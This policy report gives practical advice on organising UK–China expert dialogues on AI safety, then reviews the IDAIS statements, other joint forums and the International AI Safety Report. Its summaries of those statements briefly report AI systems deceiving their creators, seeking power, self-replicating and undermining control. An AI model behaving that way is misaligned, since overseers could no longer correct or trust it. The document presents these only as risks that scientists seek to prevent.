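Deciding the purpose comes first because it determines most of the later choices. Guest and colleagues hoped that a dialogue would either help people who influence AI understand its risks better or prepare for closer cooperation between countries. A meeting meant to improve understanding can succeed without any agreement, but one meant to prepare for cooperation needs a definite proposal and people who can take it to a ministry or a company afterwards.

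A third purpose, which Brookings draws from its US–China series with Tsinghua, is to test ideas that the governments can later disown. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part, said that people in government have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. Outsiders can do that work and let officials use whatever they find helpful. Testing ideas is probably the most realistic purpose for a new UK–China dialogue, since the two governments are not known to have met more than once through the official channel.

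Organisers then choose between holding a meeting devoted to AI and including a session on AI in a broader one. In August 2026 a China–US track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing brought together Chinese agencies, local authorities, think tanks and the Asia Society. Its agenda combined AI with political trust and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). A broad meeting like this can attract people with political influence who wouldn't come for AI alone, but it leaves little time for technical detail. Guest and colleagues preferred a narrow scope, because participants who have to cover every possible harm from AI can treat each one only superficially. A British organiser could start with an inexpensive trial by proposing one session on AI to the hosts of an existing series such as RUSI's.

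The two hosts should separately write down the purpose of the dialogue in a sentence or two, then compare what they wrote. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, they had different expectations of the agenda and of what the talks would achieve. Ryan Hass of Brookings, a former official, called the result "shambolic". In an unofficial meeting, such a mismatch usually shows on the first morning, when one delegation presents research and the other reads out its government's position on chip exports.

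### Hosts

A British think tank with security connections, such as RUSI, can get a summary to officials quickly, but those connections may worry a Chinese guest. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body, funds a separate RUSI event series on cyber statecraft. One event, *The Evolution of Chinese Cyber Statecraft*, covered Chinese hacking campaigns and how Britain should respond. This funding is not known to support the dialogue with Peking University, which went ahead twice despite these connections. A British host should still tell its partner about such ties before the partner finds them online.

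A university has more of the technical staff an AI dialogue needs than a think tank does, and Chinese scientists may find its invitation easier to accept. However, it has less direct access to ministers and must comply with its own research-security rules. One solution is for a university to host the dialogue and a think tank to brief the government afterwards.

The choice of a Chinese host is mainly between political reach and technical knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment describes Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao as leading "policy entrepreneurs", people who have worked for years to shape how China approaches AI governance. A host like this can bring ideas to policymakers, but will also have views about which ones to promote. A laboratory or university research group can explain how Chinese developers test their models, but may have no way to pass on a policy proposal.

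Asia Society saw this problem in both the American and Chinese governments, where the people who understood how to test models were not the people with authority. Britain is in a somewhat better position because AISI's testers work inside a ministry, though inviting them would make the meeting track 1.5. Two Chinese hosts, one for policy and one for science, would cover more than a single host could, but they would need longer to agree on an agenda.

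An organiser can test a possible host by asking whom it would invite and which official would read the summary. If the host would invite only its own staff, it is offering a seminar rather than a dialogue. If it still can't confirm any participants a few weeks before the meeting, it may be waiting for permission it hasn't mentioned.

The choice of chair matters as much as the choice of host. Guest and colleagues, following the handbooks, wanted facilitators to say openly why they had taken the job, because participants who later discover an undisclosed motive will stop trusting them. Chairs may hold strong opinions as long as they treat both sides fairly. When there are two hosts, each usually provides a chair, and the two alternate.

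### Participants

By May 2024, Concordia AI had counted eight AI dialogues, only two of them mainly on frontier safety. For comparison, *The State of AI Safety in China* put the number of unofficial dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone at 40 or more. The AI dialogues tend to include too few scientists and company staff alongside the foreign policy and military experts. The report also found fewer specialists in fields that overlap with AI risk, such as biosecurity and cyber security.

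More dialogues have taken place since. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that Concordia AI now counted 12 track two dialogues between China and the West. In the same month, Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, counted "a dozen" since 2023, including track 1.5 dialogues, but cited no source. Concordia AI had published its new annual report on 14 July, according to its newsletter, AI Safety in China (2026). Neither Kimmel nor Thorbecke explains what qualifies as a dialogue, and Thorbecke starts the count a year later than the 2024 report did, so these figures do not establish that the number rose by half in two years. The totals also cover the West as a whole, so they do not show how many involved Britain.

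The RUSI series partly avoids the imbalance that Concordia AI found by including a law firm and data companies, which deal with cybercrime in their work. An AI dialogue that followed its example would need to include people who build and test models.

Concordia AI's method is a good way to find Chinese scientists. It collected papers on frontier AI safety by Chinese researchers and looked at the last two or three names on each, because these authors had probably guided the work. A research group counted as important if one of these senior authors had at least three such papers. In May 2024 this search found 11 groups, including teams at Peking University, Tsinghua, Fudan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Most were in universities, and most were in Beijing or Shanghai. An organiser should repeat the search rather than reuse the list. Thorbecke, citing Concordia AI, reports that the monthly number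 of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

The same papers give a rough guide to the subjects that Chinese researchers study most. In 2024 the most common was alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, made up a much smaller share, partly because Concordia AI did not count work on models below the frontier, where much interpretability research is done.

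Companies are harder to recruit, but they will work together on a specific technical task. Staff from Baidu, Ant Group and Tencent, and from Western companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, helped write or review two standards for testing the security of AI systems, published in April 2024. An organiser who wants company engineers to take part could start by asking them to review a paper, which is easier to clear with an employer than a trip to Beijing.

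The participant list should also include a few sceptics. Kimmel polled two groups of American experts, one with experience of official talks with China and the other involved in track two work on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former negotiators were much less hopeful, on almost every topic, that government talks would achieve anything. They may be too gloomy about a new subject, but enthusiasts meeting on their own will probably overestimate what the two governments can accept. Guest and colleagues recommended inviting people with a range of views about the other country, as long as they would engage constructively.

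They also favoured inviting people from other countries, which makes a meeting look less like a contest and attracts less criticism at home. A strictly UK–China dialogue loses that advantage but offers more privacy and a simpler agenda. A facilitator from a third country would be a reasonable compromise.

About twenty people is a sensible size for a two-day meeting, since everyone can speak and the group can split in two when it gets stuck. If the dialogue continues, most should return for the next meeting, with a few places for newcomers. Poor selection is easy to recognise once the talks begin. The participants may discuss model testing at length when none of them has tested a model, or the scientists may agree on a useful step and then find that nobody knows whom to tell.

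### Funding

Foundations, governments or companies can fund a dialogue, or each side can pay its own costs. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua series, and neither the US nor the Chinese government contributed. Foundation funding supports a claim of independence, but a foundation can change its priorities after a year or two.

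A private donor may be seen as partisan. The Pugwash Conferences received a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism, and Guest and colleagues report that this seems to have damaged the conferences' credibility in the United States. A British government grant would show that officials care about the results, but Chinese participants might assume that they were talking to the government, and ministers would find it harder to distance themselves from the meeting's proposals. AI companies have money and relevant knowledge, but they also have an interest in what the experts recommend about regulation.

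The simplest arrangement for a first meeting is for each side to pay for its own travel and the host to cover the venue and meals. Critics have less to object to when neither side pays for the other's travel. However, this favours well-funded institutions, so younger scientists may need a small travel fund.

The invitation should name the source of funding, whatever it is. Trouble with a funder tends to start with a small request, such as a seat for a colleague or an early look at the summary. The organiser should refuse any request they would be embarrassed to tell the other delegation about.

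### Confidentiality

Most organisers choose the Chatham House Rule. Guest and colleagues argued that people speak more freely under it, and that a good proposal can circulate without becoming controversial because of who first suggested it. They accepted that secrecy also makes participants less accountable. Openness has helped some meetings. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, believed that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate, although the conference did not have to deal with a dispute between two governments over technology.

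Organisers also have to decide whether to publish the participants' names. Keeping the list unpublished makes it easier for people to attend if their colleagues or politicians at home would disapprove. But participants then get no credit for going, and outsiders have less reason to take the results seriously. Guest and colleagues suggested naming only some participants, with their consent.

No rule will hide the participant list from the two governments, and Guest and colleagues thought hiding it was neither possible nor desirable. The Chatham House Rule protects participants from the press and the public, but they should assume that officials in both countries can find out who attended and possibly what they said.

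Confidentiality usually fails in the details. Peking University's notice of the March 2025 meeting names no individuals but includes a group photograph. That is harmless if everyone agreed to it, but a group photograph would break the rule at a meeting where the list of participants is private. The organiser should therefore put the terms in writing, in both languages, and cover photographs, social media, recordings and automatic transcription software. If speakers don't trust the rule, they repeat what they have already published and save their real opinions for private conversation.

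### Place

Guest and colleagues recommended a venue that is comfortable, easy to reach and fairly neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland for American and Chinese participants. A neutral venue has the same appeal for British and Chinese participants, but everyone has to travel, which raises the cost and deters busy people.

Alternating meetings between the two countries is cheaper. A meeting in Beijing can include many more Chinese experts, some of whom could not easily get permission or money to go abroad, and a meeting in London can likewise include more British experts. The visitors also see something of the other country's institutions. But the home side has more people in the room and more influence over the programme. A second meeting in the other country corrects this, so the hosts should agree on it at the start.

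Another option is to meet in Shanghai around the World AI Conference in July, when many of the right people are already there. But they will be busy, and may not give their attention to a private discussion fitted between public speeches.

Online meetings suit preparation, and the first notice about the RUSI series suggests that its hosts used them in this way. They are a poor substitute for holding the main event in person. According to Guest and colleagues, informal contact helped to build trust at Pugwash and in several track two dialogues. Few participants would say anything sensitive in a video call that someone could record. The programme should leave time for long meals and a walk. If the guests go straight back to their hotel after each session, either the programme is too full or the wrong people have been invited.

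### Interpretation

Working only in English saves time and money, but it favours Chinese participants who have studied or worked abroad and already know the British arguments. It can also exclude senior figures who have more influence in China. With professional interpreters, everyone can speak precisely in their own language. Consecutive interpretation, in which the speaker pauses for the interpreter, takes up nearly half the time. Simultaneous interpretation avoids this but needs equipment and at least two interpreters who know the subject.

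Even with interpreters, the two sides may misunderstand each other because they use the same term for different aims. Kimmel gives the example of Xi Jinping's call for "secure and controllable" AI, which could refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. When a facilitator notices a misunderstanding like this, the best response is to stop and ask each side for an example of what it means.

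A shared glossary helps, and the two sides can write it together. The Brookings–Tsinghua group published one in August 2024, with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security, and updated it in January 2026. China Focus calls the glossary the most tangible output of the series. The two countries don't have to adopt the same policy, or even the same definitions, to produce one. A UK–China group could start from the Chinese entries and add British ones for a dozen terms on its own agenda.

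The interpreters should receive the glossary, the papers and the speakers' slides at least a week beforehand. If the interpreters are poorly prepared, participants may not notice during the meeting, because a fluent mistranslation makes it sound as if the two sides agree. The errors emerge when the two hosts compare their notes, so the hosts should read any agreed sentence aloud in both languages before people leave.

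### Record and follow-up

The hosts should decide before they meet what they will publish, while neither knows who will benefit from publication. In the RUSI series, a notice appears about a month after each meeting, listing the institutions and the topics. Such a notice carries little risk and at least shows that the dialogue exists. Tsinghua University's CISS and its European partner went further by publishing a summary of the main outcomes of their four meetings.

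An intermediate choice is to publish only the preparatory work. Brookings published *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing guide for a forum that follows the Chatham House Rule. Readers learn what the participants were given, while the discussion stays private. This approach would suit a first UK–China meeting well, because the hosts can check the whole guide in advance.

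A fuller joint statement would let each country's experts see that the other's are worried too. Guest and colleagues thought this could weaken a common excuse for neglecting safety, that the other side will do nothing. But a group that has to sign a text will spend much of its time negotiating it. For a first meeting, a private note to both governments and a short public notice are probably enough. One person from each side should draft them together within a week, and the participants should have a fixed period to object. If they can't agree, each host can publish its own account and label it as such.

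Follow-up needs a named person on each side, a task and a date. The task can be small, such as exchanging comments on a test method. Without a task, the next meeting is likely to begin with the same introductory presentations as the last.

A disappointing meeting isn't necessarily a reason to stop. After seven years of the Brookings series, Hass described its progress as "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. He helps to run the series and has an interest in its survival, so a funder might reasonably review a dialogue after a set number of meetings, perhaps three.

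Hosts should also discuss what they would do in a political crisis. China suspended several official dialogues with the United States, including talks on climate change, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. An unofficial group has more freedom to continue, but a Chinese university might still have to postpone a meeting. Agreeing in advance to switch to a video call, or to have two contacts stay in touch, would make it easier to resume.

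### Travel, devices and research rules

Entry rules for both countries change, so the organiser should check them for every participant's nationality before fixing the date. The invitation letter should describe the event accurately. A visitor who arrives as a tourist and then attends a meeting on security gives the authorities reason to be suspicious. Late visa decisions can unbalance a delegation, so the organiser should have a substitute ready for each essential speaker.

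British participants should treat a trip to China as a security risk for their data, and Chinese visitors to Britain may feel the same about theirs. The following precautions are inexpensive:

- Take a borrowed laptop and phone that hold only the papers for the meeting, and use temporary accounts.
- Leave unpublished research, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any means of reaching them at home.
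- Keep the devices with you, avoid unknown cables and memory sticks, and treat the venue's network as monitored.
- Share documents by a method that both hosts have approved, so that no one has to open an unexpected attachment.
- Have the participant's own institution check or wipe the devices afterwards.

The organiser should send the same instructions to both delegations. If only the British receive them, their hosts may take offence.

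Participants' remarks can be more sensitive than the items they carry. Guest and colleagues warned that a safety dialogue might spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. This could speed up development and put dangerous abilities into more hands, and employers who feared this would keep their staff away. They suggested focusing on concepts and having written guidelines against sharing technical details. Such guidelines could exclude some of the most useful exchanges about safety, which concern the details of tests. A practical rule is to discuss only published work unless both institutions have approved sharing more.

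Both sides now have to consider clearance. British universities have to consider export controls and the vetting of foreign researchers, and AI Safety in China reported in October 2026 that China had introduced new export controls on AI. Before they travel, speakers should send their slides to whoever handles these rules at their institution. A joint research project that grows out of the dialogue needs its own review, because permission to attend a meeting does not cover it. Chinese partners may regard these checks as the "overstretching" of national security that their ambassador in London criticised in 2025. They are more likely to accept the rules if the organiser explains them at the planning stage and applies them to everyone.

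Some participants can speak more freely than others, both within and between delegations. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average, which may limit what they can say. Pugwash had the same imbalance between Soviet and American scientists and still functioned. Company staff on either side have to protect their employers' interests, and a serving British official can't set government policy aside just by speaking in a personal capacity. Circulating the questions a few weeks early gives everyone time to find out what they may discuss. The chair should let people decline a question without explaining why, and should never press someone in front of colleagues from their own country.

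It also helps if participants know how little influence some of the others have. A Chinese professor may sincerely support a safety measure that the university's partner company then ignores, and a British researcher can't promise anything on behalf of AISI. If nobody explains these limits, the other side may suspect bad faith. Guest and colleagues also warned that officials at home might see the meeting as an unauthorised attempt to conduct foreign policy. Sending the Foreign Office a short note on the meeting's purpose, partner and funder before the invitations go out makes that reaction less likely.

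## International meetings that British and Chinese experts both attend

On the public record, British and Chinese specialists in frontier AI risk meet mostly in groups that also include Americans, Canadians, Singaporeans and others. Many leading developers are American, so a safety measure agreed only by British and Chinese scientists would leave out much of the industry. Krasodomski (2026) made a similar point about British diplomacy in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, arguing that Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China.

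Expert meetings can also cover subjects that governments give lower priority. The organisers of one of the large AI governance meetings of summer 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Chinese readout of the UK–China AI Dialogue also emphasised capacity building. Scientists' meetings are probably a better place to discuss deceptive models with Chinese specialists.

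Attending a larger international meeting is politically easier to justify than attending a bilateral one. A researcher at a Chinese state-backed laboratory might hesitate to accept an invitation from a London think tank, but can more easily explain a trip to hear Geoffrey Hinton, who has won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize. The same applies to a British academic whose university worries about links with China. Signatories like Hinton also give a joint statement more scientific authority than two national delegations usually could.

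The main drawback of these meetings for Britain is that the organisers set the agenda, so a specifically British question, such as how AISI's test results compare with those of a Chinese laboratory, may never come up. Follow-up is also weak. Joint statements tend to address "states" or "developers" in general, and no official in London or Beijing has the job of replying.

### How IDAIS works

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the main example of international meetings that British and Chinese experts both attend. Four computer scientists, none of whom works in Britain, convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University. Zhang is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company.

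The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. Heide also worked with Guest and Aird to write the manual that the previous section drew on, so the manual and the series share some thinking. The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, but company staff take part. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement, and Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic signed those from Venice and Shanghai.

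Each meeting produces a consensus statement in English and Chinese. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes a similar format for the Beijing and Venice meetings. On the first day, scientists and governance experts discussed the risks and possible responses, and their discussion became the basis of the statement that participants signed. On the second day, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives in Beijing, and to policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, in Venice. The Shanghai participants also met Chinese officials and technology executives after their technical sessions.

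IDAIS has not explained who writes the first draft of its statements or what happens when someone objects to a sentence. The organisers probably arrive with a draft, since twenty or thirty people could hardly write a detailed bilingual text from scratch in a day. They also prepare in person. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and his colleagues, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

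The scientists hold their own discussion before they meet officials, which keeps most of the drafting in track two. The separation isn't complete, since Ong Chen Hui, an official at Singapore's digital regulator, signed the Venice statement. A British organiser who copies the method should decide beforehand whether officials may join the drafting or only receive the finished statement.

### Five statements

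**Ditchley Park, October 2023.** The first group met at a country house near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, partnered with FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation on the event. CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), places the meeting "earlier this month". IDAIS dates the meeting to 31 October, but that is the date of the press release.

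The signatories wanted domestic regulation. Anyone creating, selling or using a model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, would have to register it. Governments would monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. The signatories also proposed "red lines", and any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Leading developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments would fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

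**Beijing, 10–11 March 2024.** The second meeting specified the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The statement opens with the possibility of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". IDAIS says Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the text the next day. This is weak evidence of official support, because hosts usually praise their guests' work and IDAIS has an interest in reporting it.

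The Safe AI Forum held the third IDAIS meeting in Venice on 5–8 September 2024 with the Berggruen Institute, a foundation that also helped pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Participants turned from what to prohibit to which institutions could enforce a prohibition. The main proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) are that states make emergency preparedness agreements, developers provide safety assurances, and independent researchers find ways to verify claims about AI systems.

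Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes how the first two might work. Under the emergency agreements, an international body would help national safety authorities coordinate, with contingency plans and procedures for reporting incidents. Countries could put pressure on one another by making access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards. Developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those drawn up in Beijing.

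The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference. Its partners were the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The subject was deception by AI systems. Earlier groups had treated this mainly as a future danger, but the Shanghai signatories cited evidence that some existing systems could, and sometimes did, undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They also wanted red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems designed to be safe from the start.

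**London, 17–19 April 2026.** The series returned to Britain for its fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society and co-hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The meeting's statement focuses on cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons by non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text in English and Chinese.

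The cyber proposals are the more urgent. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A "legal compact" would make these rules binding. Developers would give verified defenders early access to a powerful model so that they could fix weaknesses first, and governments would share signs of misuse across borders. The group also asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and for limits on access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets. It favoured removing dangerous biological information from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot then be recalled.

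The signatories also expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by about April 2027.

### How the requests changed

The change is clearest in the proposals on red lines. In 2023 the scientists asked governments to define them, and in Beijing they listed some themselves. The Venice group said developers should bear the burden of proof, and the Shanghai group asked for an international body and a means of verification. By the London meeting, the cyber proposals had become thresholds for testing and delay that a government could apply to one model at a time. These would be easier to adopt than a ban on whole types of AI, but they would commit a government to less.

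The subject narrowed too. Loss of control was central in Shanghai, but the London text discusses it only near the end, where it says cyberattacks should be taken as a warning of this and other wider risks. This may reflect how quickly hacking ability had improved. It may also reflect politics, because most governments can oppose terrorists' use of AI without accepting a rival's view of how their own companies should build it.

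The London statement's approach to testing suits Britain better than earlier proposals did. The signatories gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination, and added other jurisdictions with significant ability to develop, deploy or evaluate AI. Britain's strongest claim to a place in that group is AISI's testing work. However, the signatories asked each leading jurisdiction to build its own evaluation capacity and did not propose joint testing.

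Signatories may also change their views. Zhang Ya-Qin signed the 2023 call for developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Nine months later, at a forum in Shanghai, he suggested 10%, according to Concordia AI (2024). British officials quoting a Chinese scientist's position should check what that person has said since signing.

### Who signed

The table counts signatories by the institutions shown on the published lists. It excludes Safe AI Forum staff from the British column because the lists do not show the forum's location.

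| Meeting | Total | Based in Britain | Based in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | 4: Yang-Hui He (London Institute); Sana Khareghani (King's College London); Elizabeth Seger and Fynn Heide (both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI) | 4: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin (Tsinghua); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences); Zhang Hongjiang (Beijing Academy of AI) |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 2: Robert Trager and Toby Ord (Oxford) | 13: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying and Xue Lan (Tsinghua); Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing Academy of AI); Zeng Yi; Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI); Li Hang (ByteDance); Tian Tian (RealAI); Edward Tian (China Broadband Capital) |
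| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 1: Trager | 11: Yao, Fu, Xue, He Tianxing and Tang Jie (Tsinghua); Zhang Hongjiang and Wang Zhongyuan; Zeng Yi; Yang Yaodong; Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 2: Trager; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Cambridge) | 15: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu, Xue, He Tianxing and Xu Wei (Tsinghua); Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory); Wei Kai and Hu Naying (CAICT); Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong (Fudan); Zhu Yibo (StepFun); Tian Tian; Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |

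The lists of signatories are not fully consistent. FAR.AI's page lists Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song as Venice signatories, but IDAIS's list for that meeting omits both. Tsinghua's written accounts of the London meeting name only the four conveners as signatories, so the list published with the declaration is a better source for the British names.

The first meeting had equal numbers of British and Chinese signatories, but there have been far more Chinese ones since. Venice had eleven Chinese signatories and only one from Britain, so the imbalance is not limited to the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, which attract more local participants. Trager, who directs the Oxford initiative that co-hosted the London meeting, is the only British-based expert on the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai lists. He works on governance, as does Ó hÉigeartaigh. No one on the four lists is identified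 as AISI staff, so the British people who test frontier models have had little visible part in the series.

The Chinese group, by contrast, now has closer ties to the state's own testing work. In Shanghai, two staff members of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed for the first time. Their signatures do not commit the ministry, but people who run Chinese tests have now endorsed a text about deceptive models. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the meeting, which his laboratory helped to host, but he is not on the list of signatories and IDAIS gives no reason.

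### Differences between the English and Chinese texts

A statement in two languages can hide small disagreements or careless translation. The English text of the 2023 statement says that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese text in CHAI's release says that it will.

The Chinese and English versions of the London text differ in more places. Tsinghua AIR labels the English version the original and the Chinese version an official translation. In the English version, states should "commit to prevention efforts", which each could do alone, whereas in the Chinese version they should commit to working together on prevention. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese version.

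The definition of "non-state actors" matters most for Britain. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese footnote covers people or groups acting without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks on behalf of a state would therefore fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. In late 2025, Britain imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over cyberattacks. A British official could read the statement as covering such companies and a Chinese official could read it as excluding them, though neither reading would establish whether those two companies had worked for the state.

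These differences need not be deliberate, but they show that definitions and numbers need particular care when the two sides check a bilingual text.

### The China–Europe meetings on military AI

Tsinghua's CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation based in Geneva, run a China–Europe Track II series that is closer to a two-sided dialogue, though its subject is war. Participants came from think tanks, international organisations, technology companies and universities. Their findings are in CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes*, dated April 2026 and posted on its website on 18 June.

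The group started by listing risks that both sides could agree on. Some were technical, such as biased algorithms or data that an enemy had corrupted. Others came from users, who may trust a machine's recommendation too much or have too little time to question it. The participants also worried about deepfakes during a crisis, and about AI making it easier for a state to decide to use force.

They then worked through two scenarios. In the first, a military decision-support system at sea mistakes a civilian vessel for something else. Poor training data might cause such an error, but the participants were equally concerned that countries have no standard way to contact each other when one occurs. The second involved AI-enabled weapons in a conflict on land. The participants asked who is accountable for an unintended result: the system's designers, its operators or the people who supervise the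 decision.

The scenarios led the group to propose confidence-building measures, which reduce the chance that one side misreads the other. The group favoured starting with technical reliability and better mutual understanding, while sharing more information about vulnerabilities and serious incidents. It also suggested slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that a person has time to intervene. The published version does not specify who would call whom after an incident, or how quickly. It also omits any disagreements among the participants, except to acknowledge that China and Europe have different priorities.

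It is not known whether British experts took part, because the summary does not list the participants or their countries, and "Europe" could include Britain or mean only members of the European Union. This evidence does not justify citing the series as a UK–China dialogue. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue is the obvious organisation to ask.

The group's plans are promising for a British institution that wants to join. It recommended continuing regular expert meetings and inviting representatives of defence, foreign policy and governance bodies as observers, which would make the series track 1.5. CISS says it already does research commissioned by China's foreign, science and finance ministries, so its staff have a way to pass on results.

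The series is separate from the confidential talks between AI companies and Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, which the Financial Times reported in January 2024. The two are easy to confuse because the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue is based in Geneva.

### The International AI Safety Report

British and Chinese experts also work together on a written report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second edition in a series that countries at the Bletchley summit mandated. The series, chaired by Bengio, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the available safeguards. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

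Britain has a larger practical role in the International AI Safety Report than in IDAIS. Besides supplying the secretariat through AISI, the British government commissioned the report, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report is also numbered in the science department's research series. But the experts had full discretion over the content, and Bengio has final responsibility for it.

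The report lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi among its contributors. Zeng was probably China's nominee to the advisory panel, since he is listed in the same alphabetical group as Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and other people from governments and international bodies. The list doesn't show who wrote or challenged which passage, or how much the Chinese contributors shaped the conclusions.

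All four IDAIS conveners worked on the report, so when it agrees with an IDAIS statement, the two are not independent findings. Contributors who already know one another can settle a disputed sentence more easily, but the overlap also means that both groups may miss the same objections.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) noted at its launch. This probably makes it easier for experts from rival countries to contribute, because they can agree on evidence while their governments disagree about what to do. Bengio told Transformer that international coordination "can be informal" and that summits help it happen. He did not expect the India summit that month to produce treaties.

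The report's first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with an interim update in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. Regular editions give the secretariat a reason to keep writing to its Chinese contributors even when relations between the governments are poor. AISI should be careful about using those contacts for British business, because contributors from other countries might start to doubt that the secretariat is neutral.

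Singapore organises related meetings where scientists agree on research priorities. The participant list for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, 2025) includes Fazl Barez of Oxford, Abhishek Mishra of the British company Faculty AI, Lu Chaochao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Jingyu Wang of Tsinghua. Singapore organised a second exchange in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) states that its purpose is to encourage investment in safety research, and lists Pan Xudong of Fudan and Xiao Yajun of Huawei. These exchanges suit technical researchers who have work to compare but don't want to sign a political text.

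### Safety forums at Shanghai's World AI Conference

The World AI Conference is the largest of these meetings and the one over which China has the most control. The best-documented example is the safety forum that Concordia AI held there in July 2024. A Shanghai official opened the forum by referring to both China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration. Bengio then presented the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, which Britain had commissioned, directly to a Chinese audience.

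At the forum, Trager spoke about international standards and about reporting rules that would encourage countries to adopt those standards. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment preferred "safety in parallel" to "safety by agreement". He proposed that Chinese and American experts first compare good practice while each country improves its own safeguards. A formal agreement could come later. This approach could also suit Britain. Concordia AI put the speeches on YouTube, which helps people studying Chinese positions but discourages speakers from departing from them.

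Safety had a more official place at the 2025 conference. Concordia AI reported that CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on safety, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Zheng Nanning, an AI expert who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo that April, warned that systems able to improve themselves might escape control. IDAIS met alongside the conference, and Hinton also discussed safety in private meetings. Such side meetings are probably more useful to a British visitor than a speaking slot.

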